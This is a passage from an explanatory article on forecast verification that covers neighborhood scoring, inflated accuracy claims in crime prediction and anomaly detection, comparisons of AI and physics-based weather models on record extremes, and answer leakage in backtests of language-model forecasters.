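The FSS also favors smoother forecasts, so it reduces the double penalty without removing it. In the same example with a correlation of 0.5, the FSS is highest when the forecast fractions vary only 65% as much as the observed ones, but this smoothing raises the score only slightly, from 0.750 to 0.774. The Brier divergence skill score, a newer neighborhood score that uses a separate reference forecast such as climatology, doesn't reward over-prediction. However, smoothing raises it more, from 0.50 to 0.625 when the reference varies realistically but has no skill. Antonio recommends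 this score for events that are naturally yes or no, where percentile thresholds don't work.

### An AI model and a high-resolution model on extreme rain

The choice of window can change which of two models looks better. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) compared GraphCast with HRRR, a physics-based model widely used by US forecasters. GraphCast's grid points are roughly 21 to 27 km apart over the United States, and HRRR's are 3 km apart, so HRRR can show individual storms and is more exposed to the double penalty.

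The study used 973 daily runs of each model, from January 2022 to August 2024, and compared forecasts up to 48 hours ahead with six-hour rainfall totals at US weather stations. GraphCast's developers had used data only up to 2021, so the test period was new to the model.

Loveday and Hertneky used a neighborhood version of the CRPS instead of the FSS. They treated all of a model's values in a box around a station as an ensemble of equally likely forecasts and scored that ensemble against the station's rain gauge. For extremes, they used the threshold-weighted CRPS, counting only thresholds above the local 99th percentile of six-hour rainfall.

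| Area around the station | Values used (HRRR, GraphCast) | All rainfall | Extreme rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grid point each | 1, 1 | HRRR better for 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast better at all lead times |
| About 21 × 27 km | 63, 1 | HRRR better at all lead times | HRRR better at short lead times only |
| About 63 × 81 km | 567, 9 | HRRR better at all lead times | HRRR better at short lead times only |

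The AI model scored better on extreme rain throughout the forecast when the models were compared at single grid points, but HRRR scored better for the first part of the forecast when they were compared over equal areas. HRRR's advantage was smaller for still rarer rain, above the 99.9th percentile, where it was significantly better only at six hours with the largest boxes.

The equal-area comparison somewhat favors HRRR. In the middle row, HRRR supplies 63 values and GraphCast only one, and a reasonable spread of values usually gets a better CRPS than a single number. Some of HRRR's improvement therefore comes from having a distribution. Loveday and Hertneky chose this design because forecasters look at a model's whole map around a place, and a finer map gives them more values to consider.

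### A three-day window in crime prediction

A tolerance window also makes it easier to be right by chance, so it can inflate an accuracy claim if the baseline isn't scored with the same window.

In one well-known claim with a tolerance window, Cities Today reported that a University of Chicago model could predict crimes a week ahead with "around 90 percent accuracy". The 2022 study divided Chicago into tiles about 1,000 feet across and forecast whether each would have a violent crime, or a property crime, on a given day.

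The 90% was an average AUC, not the share of predictions that were right, and the study's results table gives 0.87 for Chicago. The researchers calculated AUC separately for each tile, so differences in crime rates between tiles didn't inflate it. But they counted a prediction as correct if a crime occurred within one day of the predicted date, a three-day window.

Violent crimes occurred on 7.7% of days in the average tile. If days were independent, there would be a 21% chance of a violent crime on at least one of any three days, so a three-day window would make an alarm on a random day almost three times as likely to count as correct.

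The effect on AUC depends on how the researchers applied the window. If they classed every three-day period as having a crime or not, a random forecaster would still have an AUC of 0.5. If they instead counted a crime as predicted when any of the three days around it had an alarm, but still counted false alarms day by day, a random forecaster would have an AUC of 0.75. Each crime would get the highest of three random scores, which beats a single random score three times out of four. The study's wording fits either method. An AUC of 0.87 closes 74% of the gap between 0.5 and a perfect score, but only 48% of the gap from 0.75.

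The researchers described their AUC as clearly higher than the 0.833 of an earlier model that forecast crime in Chicago one day ahead. Forecasting a week ahead made their task harder in one respect, but the difference in AUC is small enough that a three-day window could explain it if the earlier model didn't have one.

The study also reports accuracy in the ordinary sense, which for Chicago was 94% for violent crimes and 93% for property crimes. Going by the daily crime rates, someone who always forecast "no crime" would be right 92.3% and 93.0% of the time. (The study doesn't say how the window affects its accuracy figures, so this comparison is approximate.)

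Better evidence of skill comes from a 2017 crime forecasting contest run by the US National Institute of Justice, using data from Portland, Oregon. The Chicago researchers applied their method to the contest data and beat the best entry in 119 of 120 categories on the contest's own scores. But they did this after the outcomes were known, while the contestants had to forecast in advance.

### Point adjustment in anomaly detection

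Anomaly detectors monitor streams of sensor readings for faults or attacks, which can last for hundreds or thousands of readings. For years, researchers scored them with point adjustment, a rule that gives a detector credit for a whole anomaly if it flags any reading during it. They reasoned that operators need only one alert to act. But each falsely flagged reading counts as only one error, while a single lucky alarm can earn credit for a thousand readings.

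Suppose anomalies last 1,000 readings each and make up 5% of the data, and a detector flags 0.5% of readings at random. It has a 99.3% chance of flagging at least one reading in any given anomaly. After adjustment, its hit rate is 99.3%, and 91% of its flagged readings count as correct. Its F1 is therefore 0.95, compared with 0.01 without adjustment.

Kim, Choi and colleagues found the same effect on five standard data sets in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022). They gave every reading a random score and chose the alarm threshold that gave the best result, as was usual for real detectors. The last column gives the highest adjusted F1 among the seven published detectors they compared.

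| Data set | Random, unadjusted F1 | Random, adjusted F1 | Best published detector, adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.216 | 0.969 | 0.935 |
| WADI (water distribution) | 0.109 | 0.965 | 0.855 |
| MSL (Mars rover mission) | 0.190 | 0.931 | 0.927 |
| SMAP (satellite) | 0.227 | 0.961 | 0.942 |
| SMD (computer servers) | 0.080 | 0.804 | 0.944 |

Random scores beat every published detector on four of the five data sets. The exception was SMD, where anomalies average only about 90 readings, so a random detector gets fewer chances to hit each one.

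Some of the detectors were much better than random. On the SWaT data, for example, the best had an unadjusted F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.216 for the random detector. After adjustment, the random detector scored slightly higher.

Kim and colleagues proposed giving credit for a whole anomaly only if the detector flags more than K% of it. They suggested averaging F1 over all values of K from 0 to 100. On SWaT, a trained detector averaged 0.88 and a random one averaged 0.41.

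### Changes since 2022

Researchers have since adopted several replacements for point adjustment. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether random detectors can still score well under them. The main test used 250 time series with one anomaly each. Lyu counted a metric as inflated on a series if a detector without skill reached 90% of the best score among six real detectors. The table shows how often this happened when someone ran such detectors once and when someone reported only the best of many runs.

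| Metric | One run | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 (credit for alarms near the anomaly) | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC (AUC averaged over tolerance windows) | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR (the same, using precision and hit rate) | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| K% rule with K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |

The replacements are a real improvement because none is easy to exploit with a single run. Choosing the best of several runs brings back much of the problem for the first two metrics. When a series has only one short anomaly, a random detector's AUC varies widely by chance, so the best of many runs can be high. Its precision can't rise much above the base rate, which was typically 0.34% here, so metrics based on precision are harder to inflate this way. Lyu recommends that researchers use those metrics and either report a single run or state how many they made.

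A high score on some of these metrics means little without a baseline. A random detector, for example, typically gets an affiliation F1 of 0.68 in a single run. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) corrects for this by calculating what a random detector would score with the same tolerance window and using that as the reference in the ordinary skill formula. With a nine-cell window, this correction reduces the score of the storm four cells out of place from 0.56 to (0.56 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.19. The storm one cell out of place still scores 0.80 after the correction.

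### AI tasks that suit neighborhood scoring

Neighborhood scoring suits AI systems that predict events such as floods, wildfires, disease outbreaks and equipment failures, if a forecast that gets the place, time or size slightly wrong is still useful. The right window depends on what people will do with the forecast. A fire service that moves crews between districts can use a forecast that is 10 km off, but a family deciding whether to leave home may not be able to. Evaluators should choose the window before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that favors their system.

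For predictions of sizes and dates, such as a product's release date, evaluators can often use the CRPS instead of a window. The CRPS penalizes far misses more than near ones, so evaluators don't have to choose a cutoff for what counts as close enough.

The method doesn't suit questions whose wrong answers have no meaningful distance from the right one. On a multiple-choice test, option B is no closer to C than A is. Even numerical answers can be like this, since a phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person. And if a chatbot gets two letters of a drug's name wrong, it may have named a different drug.

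## Controlled comparisons of AI and physics-based weather models

Weather forecasting allows unusually clean comparisons between AI models and the physics-based systems they might replace. Weather services archive their physics-based forecasts, so researchers can score both kinds of model on the same places and hours. They usually compare AI models with forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs two kinds of physics-based forecast. HRES is a single high-resolution forecast, and the European ensemble is a set of about 50 forecasts that start from slightly different estimates of the current weather.

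AI developers usually report the share of "targets" on which their model had the smaller error, and these shares are very high. But a study from April 2026 found that physics-based forecasts were still better for record-breaking weather, while a study from October 2026 found that AI forecasts were better for record heat. Much of the disagreement comes from which forecasts each team compared and how they scored them.

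### What winning 90% of targets means

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) compared the GraphCast model with HRES on 1,380 targets, and GraphCast had the lower root mean squared error on 90.3% of them. A target is one weather variable at one height and one lead time (how far ahead the forecast is for), such as the temperature about 1.5 km up, three days ahead. The targets covered 69 combinations of variable and height (five variables at 13 heights and four more at the surface), each at 20 lead times from 12 hours to 10 days. For each target, Lam and colleagues averaged the squared errors over the globe and a year of forecasts.

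GenCast, a later model from Google DeepMind, produces ensembles. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (*GenCast*, 2023) used the CRPS to compare it with the European ensemble and reported that it did significantly better on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. Google DeepMind (2024) gave the figure as 97.2%. The headline figure in *WeatherNext 2*, Google's announcement of the next model, is 99.9%.

| AI model | Opponent | Score | Test year | Targets won |
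|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | HRES | Root mean squared error | 2018 | 90.3% |
| GenCast | European ensemble | CRPS | 2019 | 97.4% |
| WeatherNext 2 | GenCast | CRPS | 2023 | 99.9% |

Each row compares a model with a different baseline, so the percentages don't show progress along one scale. WeatherNext 2's 99.9% comes from a comparison with Google's previous model, not a physics-based one. Changing the baseline and the score can greatly change the result. For example, when Price and colleagues made an ensemble out of GraphCast by varying its starting conditions, it beat the European ensemble on only 27% of targets.

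Results for different targets are also correlated. A model that forecasts temperature well at one height on day five will probably do so at the next height and twelve hours later, so wins and losses cluster. GraphCast failed to beat HRES significantly on about 139 targets, and about 135 of those were at the top two of the 13 heights, in or near the stratosphere. Excluding the top height raises its share of significant wins from 89.9% to 96.9%, and excluding the top two raises it to 99.7%. Lam and colleagues used a standard list of heights, so they didn't choose it to suit their model. But a different list could have produced a very different percentage for the same forecasts.

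The share of targets a model wins also doesn't show how large its gains are. A model with 0.1% less error than another on every target would win 100% of them. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on WeatherNext 2, reports an average improvement of 6.5% over GenCast and a maximum of 18%. GenCast won a smaller share of its targets than WeatherNext 2 did, but its advantage over the European ensemble was 10–30% for many near-surface variables in the first few days of the forecast.

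Lam and colleagues tested whether GraphCast outperformed HRES because its forecasts are smoother, since squared error favors smooth forecasts through the double penalty. They blurred each model's forecasts by the amount that minimized its error. GraphCast still had lower error on 88.0% of targets, so smoothness accounts for little of its advantage in squared error.

None of the three scorecards includes rain, because the developers did not trust the rainfall data they would have used for scoring. Google reports that the newer WeatherNext 3 has Brier scores and CRPS for rain "up to" 50% lower than those of physics-based forecasts when judged against satellite estimates. The 50% figure is the best case, and an average would be more informative.

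We also can't learn much about rare events from a model's share of wins. Alet and colleagues estimated how useful WeatherNext 2 and GenCast would be to people deciding whether to prepare for extreme weather. WeatherNext 2 beat GenCast on 99.9% of targets, but by this measure it only matched GenCast for temperatures above the 99.99th percentile. It did better than GenCast for extreme wind.

### Record heat, cold and wind

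*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can forecast weather more extreme than anything in their training data. It compared the physics-based model HRES with the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather (from Huawei) and Fuxi (from a team in Shanghai). All three AI models are deterministic, meaning they give a single forecast with no statement of uncertainty.

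They divided the land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells and found each cell's highest and lowest temperature and strongest wind for each calendar month over the years 1979 to 2017. Most of the AI models' training data came from those years. They counted any later value beyond these limits as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave could set records in many neighboring cells.

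Heat records hardly affect an average score, even when there are this many. With two observation times a day, they made up about one in 1,100 cases. If a model's squared error on them were ten times its usual size, its average squared error for the year would rise by less than 1%.

Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models forecast wind better at almost all lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost all lead times. The gap was widest for short-range forecasts and narrowed beyond five days. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2018.

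The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Most of that error was bias. The forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, as if they had a soft upper and lower limit at each location. HRES also tended to underestimate the largest heat and wind records, but by much less.

The AI models forecast too few records as well. The preprint, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, gives the correlation between forecast records and observed ones, two days ahead:

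| Record | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | Fuxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Cold | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Wind | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

For heat, the AI models' forecasts correlated with one another at 0.60 to 0.64, more closely than with the actual weather. The models were therefore often wrong about the same events, perhaps because they were trained on the same data. Averaging the three models' forecasts would not remove these shared errors.

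### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on days when a record fell rewards exaggeration, because it leaves out the false alarms. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

Suppose that on each of many July days, the best forecast for a town is 30 degrees. Actual temperatures follow a normal distribution around 30 with a standard deviation of 3, and the record to beat is 35. It falls on about 5% of the days. The table compares three forecasters who all know these facts:

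| Forecaster | Root mean squared error, all days | Root mean squared error, record days |
|---|---|---|
| States the mean, 30 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Always states 36 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Draws a temperature at random from the distribution | 4.2 | 7.0 |

The forecaster who says 36 every day is the worst of the three overall and by far the best on record days.

Zhang and colleagues recognized the problem and ran a check that selected cases by forecast instead of outcome. They kept only the cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors. Exaggerating does not help a system in such a test, since its false alarms count. But because both models had to forecast a record, the check excluded false alarms made by HRES alone, and the sample was much smaller than the original.

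A second check by Zhang and colleagues is more convincing. They raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts by a multiple of their usual variation, which trades misses against false alarms. This let GraphCast compensate for forecasts that were not extreme enough. At any given hit rate, a larger share of the records forecast by HRES came true than of those forecast by GraphCast. The correlations in the table above also take false alarms into account, so the evidence for HRES does not come only from selected days.

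### Whether the comparison matched like with like

In the October study, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object that HRES and the deterministic AI models forecast different quantities. A model trained to minimize squared error forecasts the mean of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one possible outcome. In the example above, the mean is 30 degrees every day, so a perfect forecaster of the mean would never forecast a record.

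This explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but it doesn't fully explain their larger errors on record days. The third forecaster in the table issues one possible outcome and forecasts records at the right rate, but still does worse on record days than the forecaster who states the mean. To do better than the AI models on record days, HRES needed better information or some other advantage.

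Wessel and colleagues' own data suggest the same. On days that broke a heat record, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the European ensemble's average more than 80% of the time, whereas a random ensemble member would do so about half the time. One likely reason is that, until mid-2023, HRES had a grid twice as fine as the ensemble's. Both teams also scored HRES against its own starting conditions (ECMWF's estimate of the weather at the moment each forecast begins), which contain the same fine detail about mountains and coasts.

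The April result is sound for the deterministic models. Readers could easily apply it to AI forecasting in general, and Zhang and colleagues thought probabilistic AI models would probably have similar trouble. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Fischer calling the study a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. It also quotes Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher who was not involved in the study, describing the tested models as an "older generation".

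### Probabilistic models on record heat

Wessel and colleagues compared two newer AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the version of GenCast that Google runs on current weather data), with the European ensemble on forecasts of 2022 land temperatures up to five days ahead. They set the threshold for a record in advance, using the 1979–2017 maximum for each place, month and hour, and scored every forecast on whether the temperature would exceed it. They included days without records, so overpredicting records would have worsened a model's score.

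Wessel and colleagues also included a stronger physics-based baseline, which they made by post-processing the physics-based forecasts. Post-processing uses past errors to correct the forecasts for each place, and weather services seldom issue model output without it. Wessel and colleagues used a common method that fits a normal distribution to the ensemble's mean and spread, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

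The first two columns of figures below are for forecasts 72 hours ahead. The last gives the range over all lead times.

| Forecast | Brier skill on heat records | Records observed per record expected | Records above every ensemble member |
|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble, raw | 0% (reference) | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| European ensemble, post-processed | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
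| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

Both AI models scored clearly better than the raw physics ensemble at every lead time and for every threshold from the 90th percentile up to records. For London on July 19, 2022, when the temperature passed the old record, every member of the European ensemble predicted too low a temperature both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

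However, much of the advantage disappears with the better baseline. Simple post-processing gave the European ensemble a skill of 14%, more than half of WeatherNext 2's 24%. With the post-processed ensemble as the reference, WeatherNext 2 has a skill of 1 − 0.76/0.86, or about 12%, and WeatherGen about 8%. These figures are closer to what a weather service would gain by switching, but they may still be too high because services use more elaborate corrections.

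The last column of the table shows the forecaster's dilemma again, because it counts only cases in which a record was broken. The post-processed ensemble does as well as WeatherNext 2 on that measure, but it missed few records partly because it forecast about 39% more than occurred (1/0.72). The Brier score also counts those false alarms, which is why the two systems' Brier scores differ.

### Calibration in the tail

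A forecaster can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for extremes. Over all temperatures, the post-processed ensemble was about as well calibrated as the AI models, but it greatly overstated the chance of a record. Wessel and colleagues therefore tested tail calibration, which is calibration for extreme values.

The first concerns how often extremes happen. If the stated probabilities of a record add up to 100 over many cases, about 100 records should occur. The third column of the table compares the expected and actual counts. For every 100 records implied by the raw European ensemble's probabilities, 148 occurred.

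The second concerns how far temperatures exceed the threshold. It uses only the cases in which the temperature passed the threshold, and compares those outcomes with the part of each forecast distribution above it. Half the outcomes should lie above the median of that part, a tenth in its top tenth, and so on. For both AI models, the observed shares were within 2 percentage points of the ideal at every level.

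Like ordinary calibration, tail calibration is possible without skill, but here the same models also had the best Brier scores.

The two 2026 studies show that poor verification can understate a system's accuracy as well as overstate it. Judging by the accuracy of single forecasts on record days would have ranked physics-based forecasting first, whereas scoring probabilities on every day ranked the AI ensembles first for heat. The rankings differed even though one of those ensembles, GenCast, was already public when the April study appeared.

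### Disagreement about which records fell

Researchers often score forecasts against a gridded estimate of the weather rather than thermometer readings. One such estimate is ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather and the main training data for most AI models. Another is the set of HRES starting conditions. The choice matters little for averages, but the two differ greatly on extremes. Under the same thresholds, the HRES starting conditions contain 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, with only 317,268 in both.

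Zhang and colleagues mostly scored each model against its own source data, which was ERA5 for the AI models and the starting conditions for HRES. They also scored operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the starting conditions, and HRES still did better. Wessel and colleagues got the results above by scoring against the starting conditions, which Google had also used to fine-tune both AI models. When they scored against ERA5 instead, the raw physics ensemble had a better Brier score for records at 72 hours, but not at 84 hours. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern in 2020, scoring best against ERA5 and worst against the starting conditions.

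Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against observations from 5,778 weather stations. The AI models also did better there, but WeatherNext 2's skill on records at 72 hours fell from 24% to 10%, and at 84 hours it was 19%. The raw AI ensemble forecasts missed 50–52% of station records entirely, compared with 62–63% for the European ensemble. The much lower miss rates in the table apply to averages over grid cells.

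The study also covers only one year and one variable, temperature, which is easier to forecast and score than rain or wind gusts because it varies smoothly from place to place. The results also vary by region, and WeatherGen's skill on records was only 1–2% in Australia and the southern part of the Southern Hemisphere.

*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with its AI ensemble at 9,246 weather stations from September to November 2025. For wind, however, the raw physics forecasts had a better CRPS at every lead time, and the AI model's skill relative to them was about −4%. The physics model's finer grid, with points about 9 km apart compared with about 30 km for the AI model, may partly explain the difference.

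The raw AI and physics-based ensembles both did worse than a climatology made from each station's latest 50 wind observations. After post-processing, both beat climatology up to 11 days ahead, and the physics-based forecasts kept a significant lead mainly in the first four days. An evaluator who compared only the two raw ensembles would have found a clear winner and missed that neither was worth using at those stations without correction. The test covered only 79 days, so it can't show which model forecasts wind better over a whole year.

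### What average scores leave untested

*Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) lists what the usual scores leave out. The article draws on a 2024 workshop of forecasters and verification researchers at the University of Reading. Besides extremes and rain, they are concerned about short test periods, because most evaluations cover a year or a few years and some weather patterns change over longer periods. They also warn that forecast suppliers have a reason to choose the scores, variables and periods that make their forecasts look best.

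Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on squared error and WeatherNext 2 on the CRPS, then tested each model on the score it was trained to improve. This raises the question of whether the test is circular. For a proper score such as the CRPS, this isn't cheating, because honest forecasts score best. But the CRPS used to train WeatherNext 2 scores one variable at one place at a time, so a model could in principle get each place right and still combine them into impossible weather maps.

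Alet and colleagues therefore tested WeatherNext 2 on quantities they had not trained it on directly. It beat GenCast by an average of 8.7% on means over larger areas, 7.5% on the highest values within those areas, and 4.8% on wind speed calculated from its two components. It also forecast the tracks of tropical cyclones about as well three days ahead as GenCast did two days ahead, though some of that gain came from its shorter time steps. These results make it unlikely that WeatherNext 2 merely learned to do well on its training score.

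Physical consistency is harder to check. Programmers build laws such as the conservation of mass into a physics-based model, so a violation means they made an error. An AI model learns such regularities only from data. Bröcker and colleagues point out that an AI model's correct behavior in one storm is therefore weaker evidence about the next. They cite a study of Storm Ciarán, which hit Britain and western Europe in November 2023. AI models forecast its track well but underestimated its strongest winds.

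AI weather models can score well and still produce unrealistic detail. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* summarizes a study by Hisu Kim, Jin-Ho Yoon and colleagues, who examined a year of GenCast's winds at the height of the jet stream. At scales above about 400 km, the differences between ensemble members grew much as they do in the real atmosphere. At smaller scales, the winds resembled random noise. Energy at the smallest scales decreased over time in physics-based forecasts but increased in GenCast. The researchers found a similar pattern in ECMWF's AI ensemble. They still regard GenCast's scores on standard measures as an advance, but the noise blurs the sharp edges of the jet stream. Alet and colleagues likewise found faint honeycomb patterns in some of WeatherNext 2's humidity maps, matching the shape of the mesh the model uses for its calculations.

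## Language-model forecasters tested on past events

Developers tested GraphCast and GenCast on weather that had already happened. Meteorologists call such forecasts hindcasts, meaning they are produced after the event from information said to have been available before it. AI researchers call this kind of test a backtest, and most claims that language models forecast as well as expert humans are based on backtests. Backtests are popular because a developer can score thousands of old questions at once, but must wait a year to score a question about next year's inflation. However, a language model's training data may already include the answers to the old questions.

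### Hindcasts and artificial skill

Weather services keep hindcast scores apart from the scores of forecasts they issued in real time, because hindcasting is usually easier. *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading* gives two reasons for this in El Niño forecasting. Hindcasters have more complete data on the starting conditions, and they can tune a model on the same events later used to test it. Climate scientists call the resulting advantage artificial skill, because forecasters could not have had it at the time.

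Choosing a method by its performance on the same cases used to score it is enough to produce artificial skill. Suppose a researcher tries 20 worthless predictors of winter rainfall on the same 30 past winters. By chance alone, the best of them will have a correlation of about 0.35 with the rainfall, but it will have no skill at predicting the next winter's rainfall.

Cross-validation reduces this problem in the same way as the cross-fitting used for recalibration. *Role of evolving sea surface temperature modes of variability*, for example, scored its rainfall model on each of the seven decades from 1949 to 2018 after fitting it to the other six. Developers of language models can't easily do the same, because they would have to retrain the whole model for each decade they left out of the training text.

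### How the answer gets into the test

The most obvious way for a model to learn the outcome of a past event is through its training data. Developers state a cutoff date for this data, but these dates are approximate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Presidents Biden and Xi had met that year, it answered that it had no information about a meeting. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. The press was already discussing a November visit in October, so the answer may have been a guess. The model's release date is a safer limit on what its training data could include.

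Many forecasting systems also search the web, and search engines don't reliably exclude later information. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Even when the pages are authentically old, their ranking can reveal the answer because it comes from today's search engine. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

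The choice of questions can reveal answers too. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who finds the question in a set of resolved questions in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark and 10% in another could be answered by similar deductions, without forecasting.

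Questions written from news reports are more likely to give away their answers, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand. To measure how much the wording gave away, the researchers trained a small 2021 language model to answer questions from this benchmark without any news articles. It got up to 80% of four-option questions right, where chance is 25%. On yes/no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it got only 55% and 59% right, where chance is 50%.

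Paleka and colleagues acknowledge having no proof that fixing these flaws would lower the published scores. It is easier to show that a system could have benefited from them than to measure how much it did.

### How much a leak is worth

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) measures how much leaked information improves a forecast's score. It starts from a simple model in which the leak moves a forecast part of the way toward the outcome. Suppose a forecast made without leaked information is 40% and the event happens, for a Brier score of 0.36. A vague memory of the outcome that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, cuts the score to 0.09. Moving halfway gives three quarters of the improvement that knowing the answer would give. Moving a fraction *w* of the way multiplies the Brier score by (1 − *w*)². The improvement is largest on questions where the forecast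 would have been badly wrong without the leak.

The researchers then planted leaks in the training data. They further trained two copies of an open model on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments) of text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that they removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. A single document about a question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063.

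Evaluators usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check doesn't work. They gave five leading models only questions resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions. Models know more about the period around their cutoff than about later months, and this legitimate knowledge affects scores in the same way as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that evaluators can't separate the two without outside information, however many backtest questions they use.

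The exact cutoff date is one source of outside information. A model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, so a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff suggests leakage. Zhang and Stadie found such a drop for GPT-5.5, equal to 0.078 in Brier score (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). In the experiment with planted leaks, the drop was about twice the average gain per question, so the 0.078 isn't a direct estimate of how much leakage improved the model's score. On dated coding problems, the same kind of test found significant drops for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at their own cutoffs. On forecasting questions, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in the other models they tested at their own cutoffs, but those tests could have missed effects of 0.05 or more, which is much larger than the published differences between AI and human forecasters.

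### A superhuman claim from 2024

In 2024 Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety claimed that a system built on GPT-4o could forecast better than a human crowd. On 177 past Metaculus questions, it had a Brier score of 0.0934 and the crowd had 0.0952. The researchers had recalibrated the system's forecasts but not the crowd's. Before recalibration, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

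The lead of 0.0018 was also tiny for so few questions. Changing one forecast from 90% to 10% on an event that didn't happen would improve the average by 0.0045. Danny Halawi, who had built an earlier AI forecaster, tried the system on other questions and found the result did not hold up.

Phan's team filtered out articles that contained later information. Paleka and colleagues point out that this filtering can help a system, because it may remove articles that originally pointed to the wrong answer and were updated after the event. GPT-4o is long outdated, so the failure of this claim is weak evidence of what current models can do.

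### The AIA Forecaster

In November 2025, the investment firm Bridgewater made a more careful claim. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten copies of a language model search the news and forecast independently. A supervising model looks for disagreements between them and searches again to settle them. A formula then moves the forecast further from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious.

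They compared it with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, on past questions from the benchmark ForecastBench. They also compared it with market prices on a harder set of heavily traded prediction markets. The table gives Brier scores:

| Test | Forecasts | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, original set | 498 | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | not available |
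| ForecastBench, updated set | 602 | 0.1099 | 0.1152 | not available |
| ForecastBench, market questions only | 76 | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.0965 |
| Heavily traded markets | 1,610 | 0.1258 | not available | 0.1106 |

No superforecasters took part in the test on heavily traded markets, so the only human benchmark in the last row is the market price of 0.1106.

On ForecastBench, the differences between the system and the superforecasters are small enough to be due to chance. The final formula also accounts for part of the result, since the system scored 0.1125 on the original set without it. Alur and colleagues therefore applied the same kind of adjustment to the superforecasters' forecasts, at the strength that gave them the best score, and the system still scored slightly better.

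On the heavily traded markets, the system's skill relative to the market price is 1 − 0.1258/0.1106, or −14%. A mixture of about two thirds market price and one third AIA Forecaster scored 0.106, a skill of about 4%. The system therefore seems to have added information that the price lacked. Leakage could produce the same result, though, because an article written after the event also contains information that traders didn't have.

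Alur and colleagues looked for leaks more thoroughly than most. In one case, a search about a company's shares as of July 2024 returned the price from July 2025, taken from a live display on an old page. They used a language model to check search results for such leaks, audited 502 of its classifications by hand, and estimated that 1.65% of search results contained leaked information. Removing all the flagged results changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

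That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the checker missed 9 of the 25 leaks in the audit. A low leak rate per search result can also affect many questions. If each question drew on ten results and leaks occurred at random, about 15% of questions would have at least one leak.

The same report shows how leakage can make a forecasting system look better than it is. When the researchers used the open model GPT-OSS-120B in their system, it scored 0.1076 on the heavily traded markets, apparently beating the market price. They then found that 17% of its news searches had leaked, affecting 57% of the benchmark, and called the result a "mirage". On live markets, where leakage is impossible, their system scored 0.1002 against the market's 0.1111, but only 64 markets had closed, too few to establish a difference.

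### The Financial Times test on interest rates

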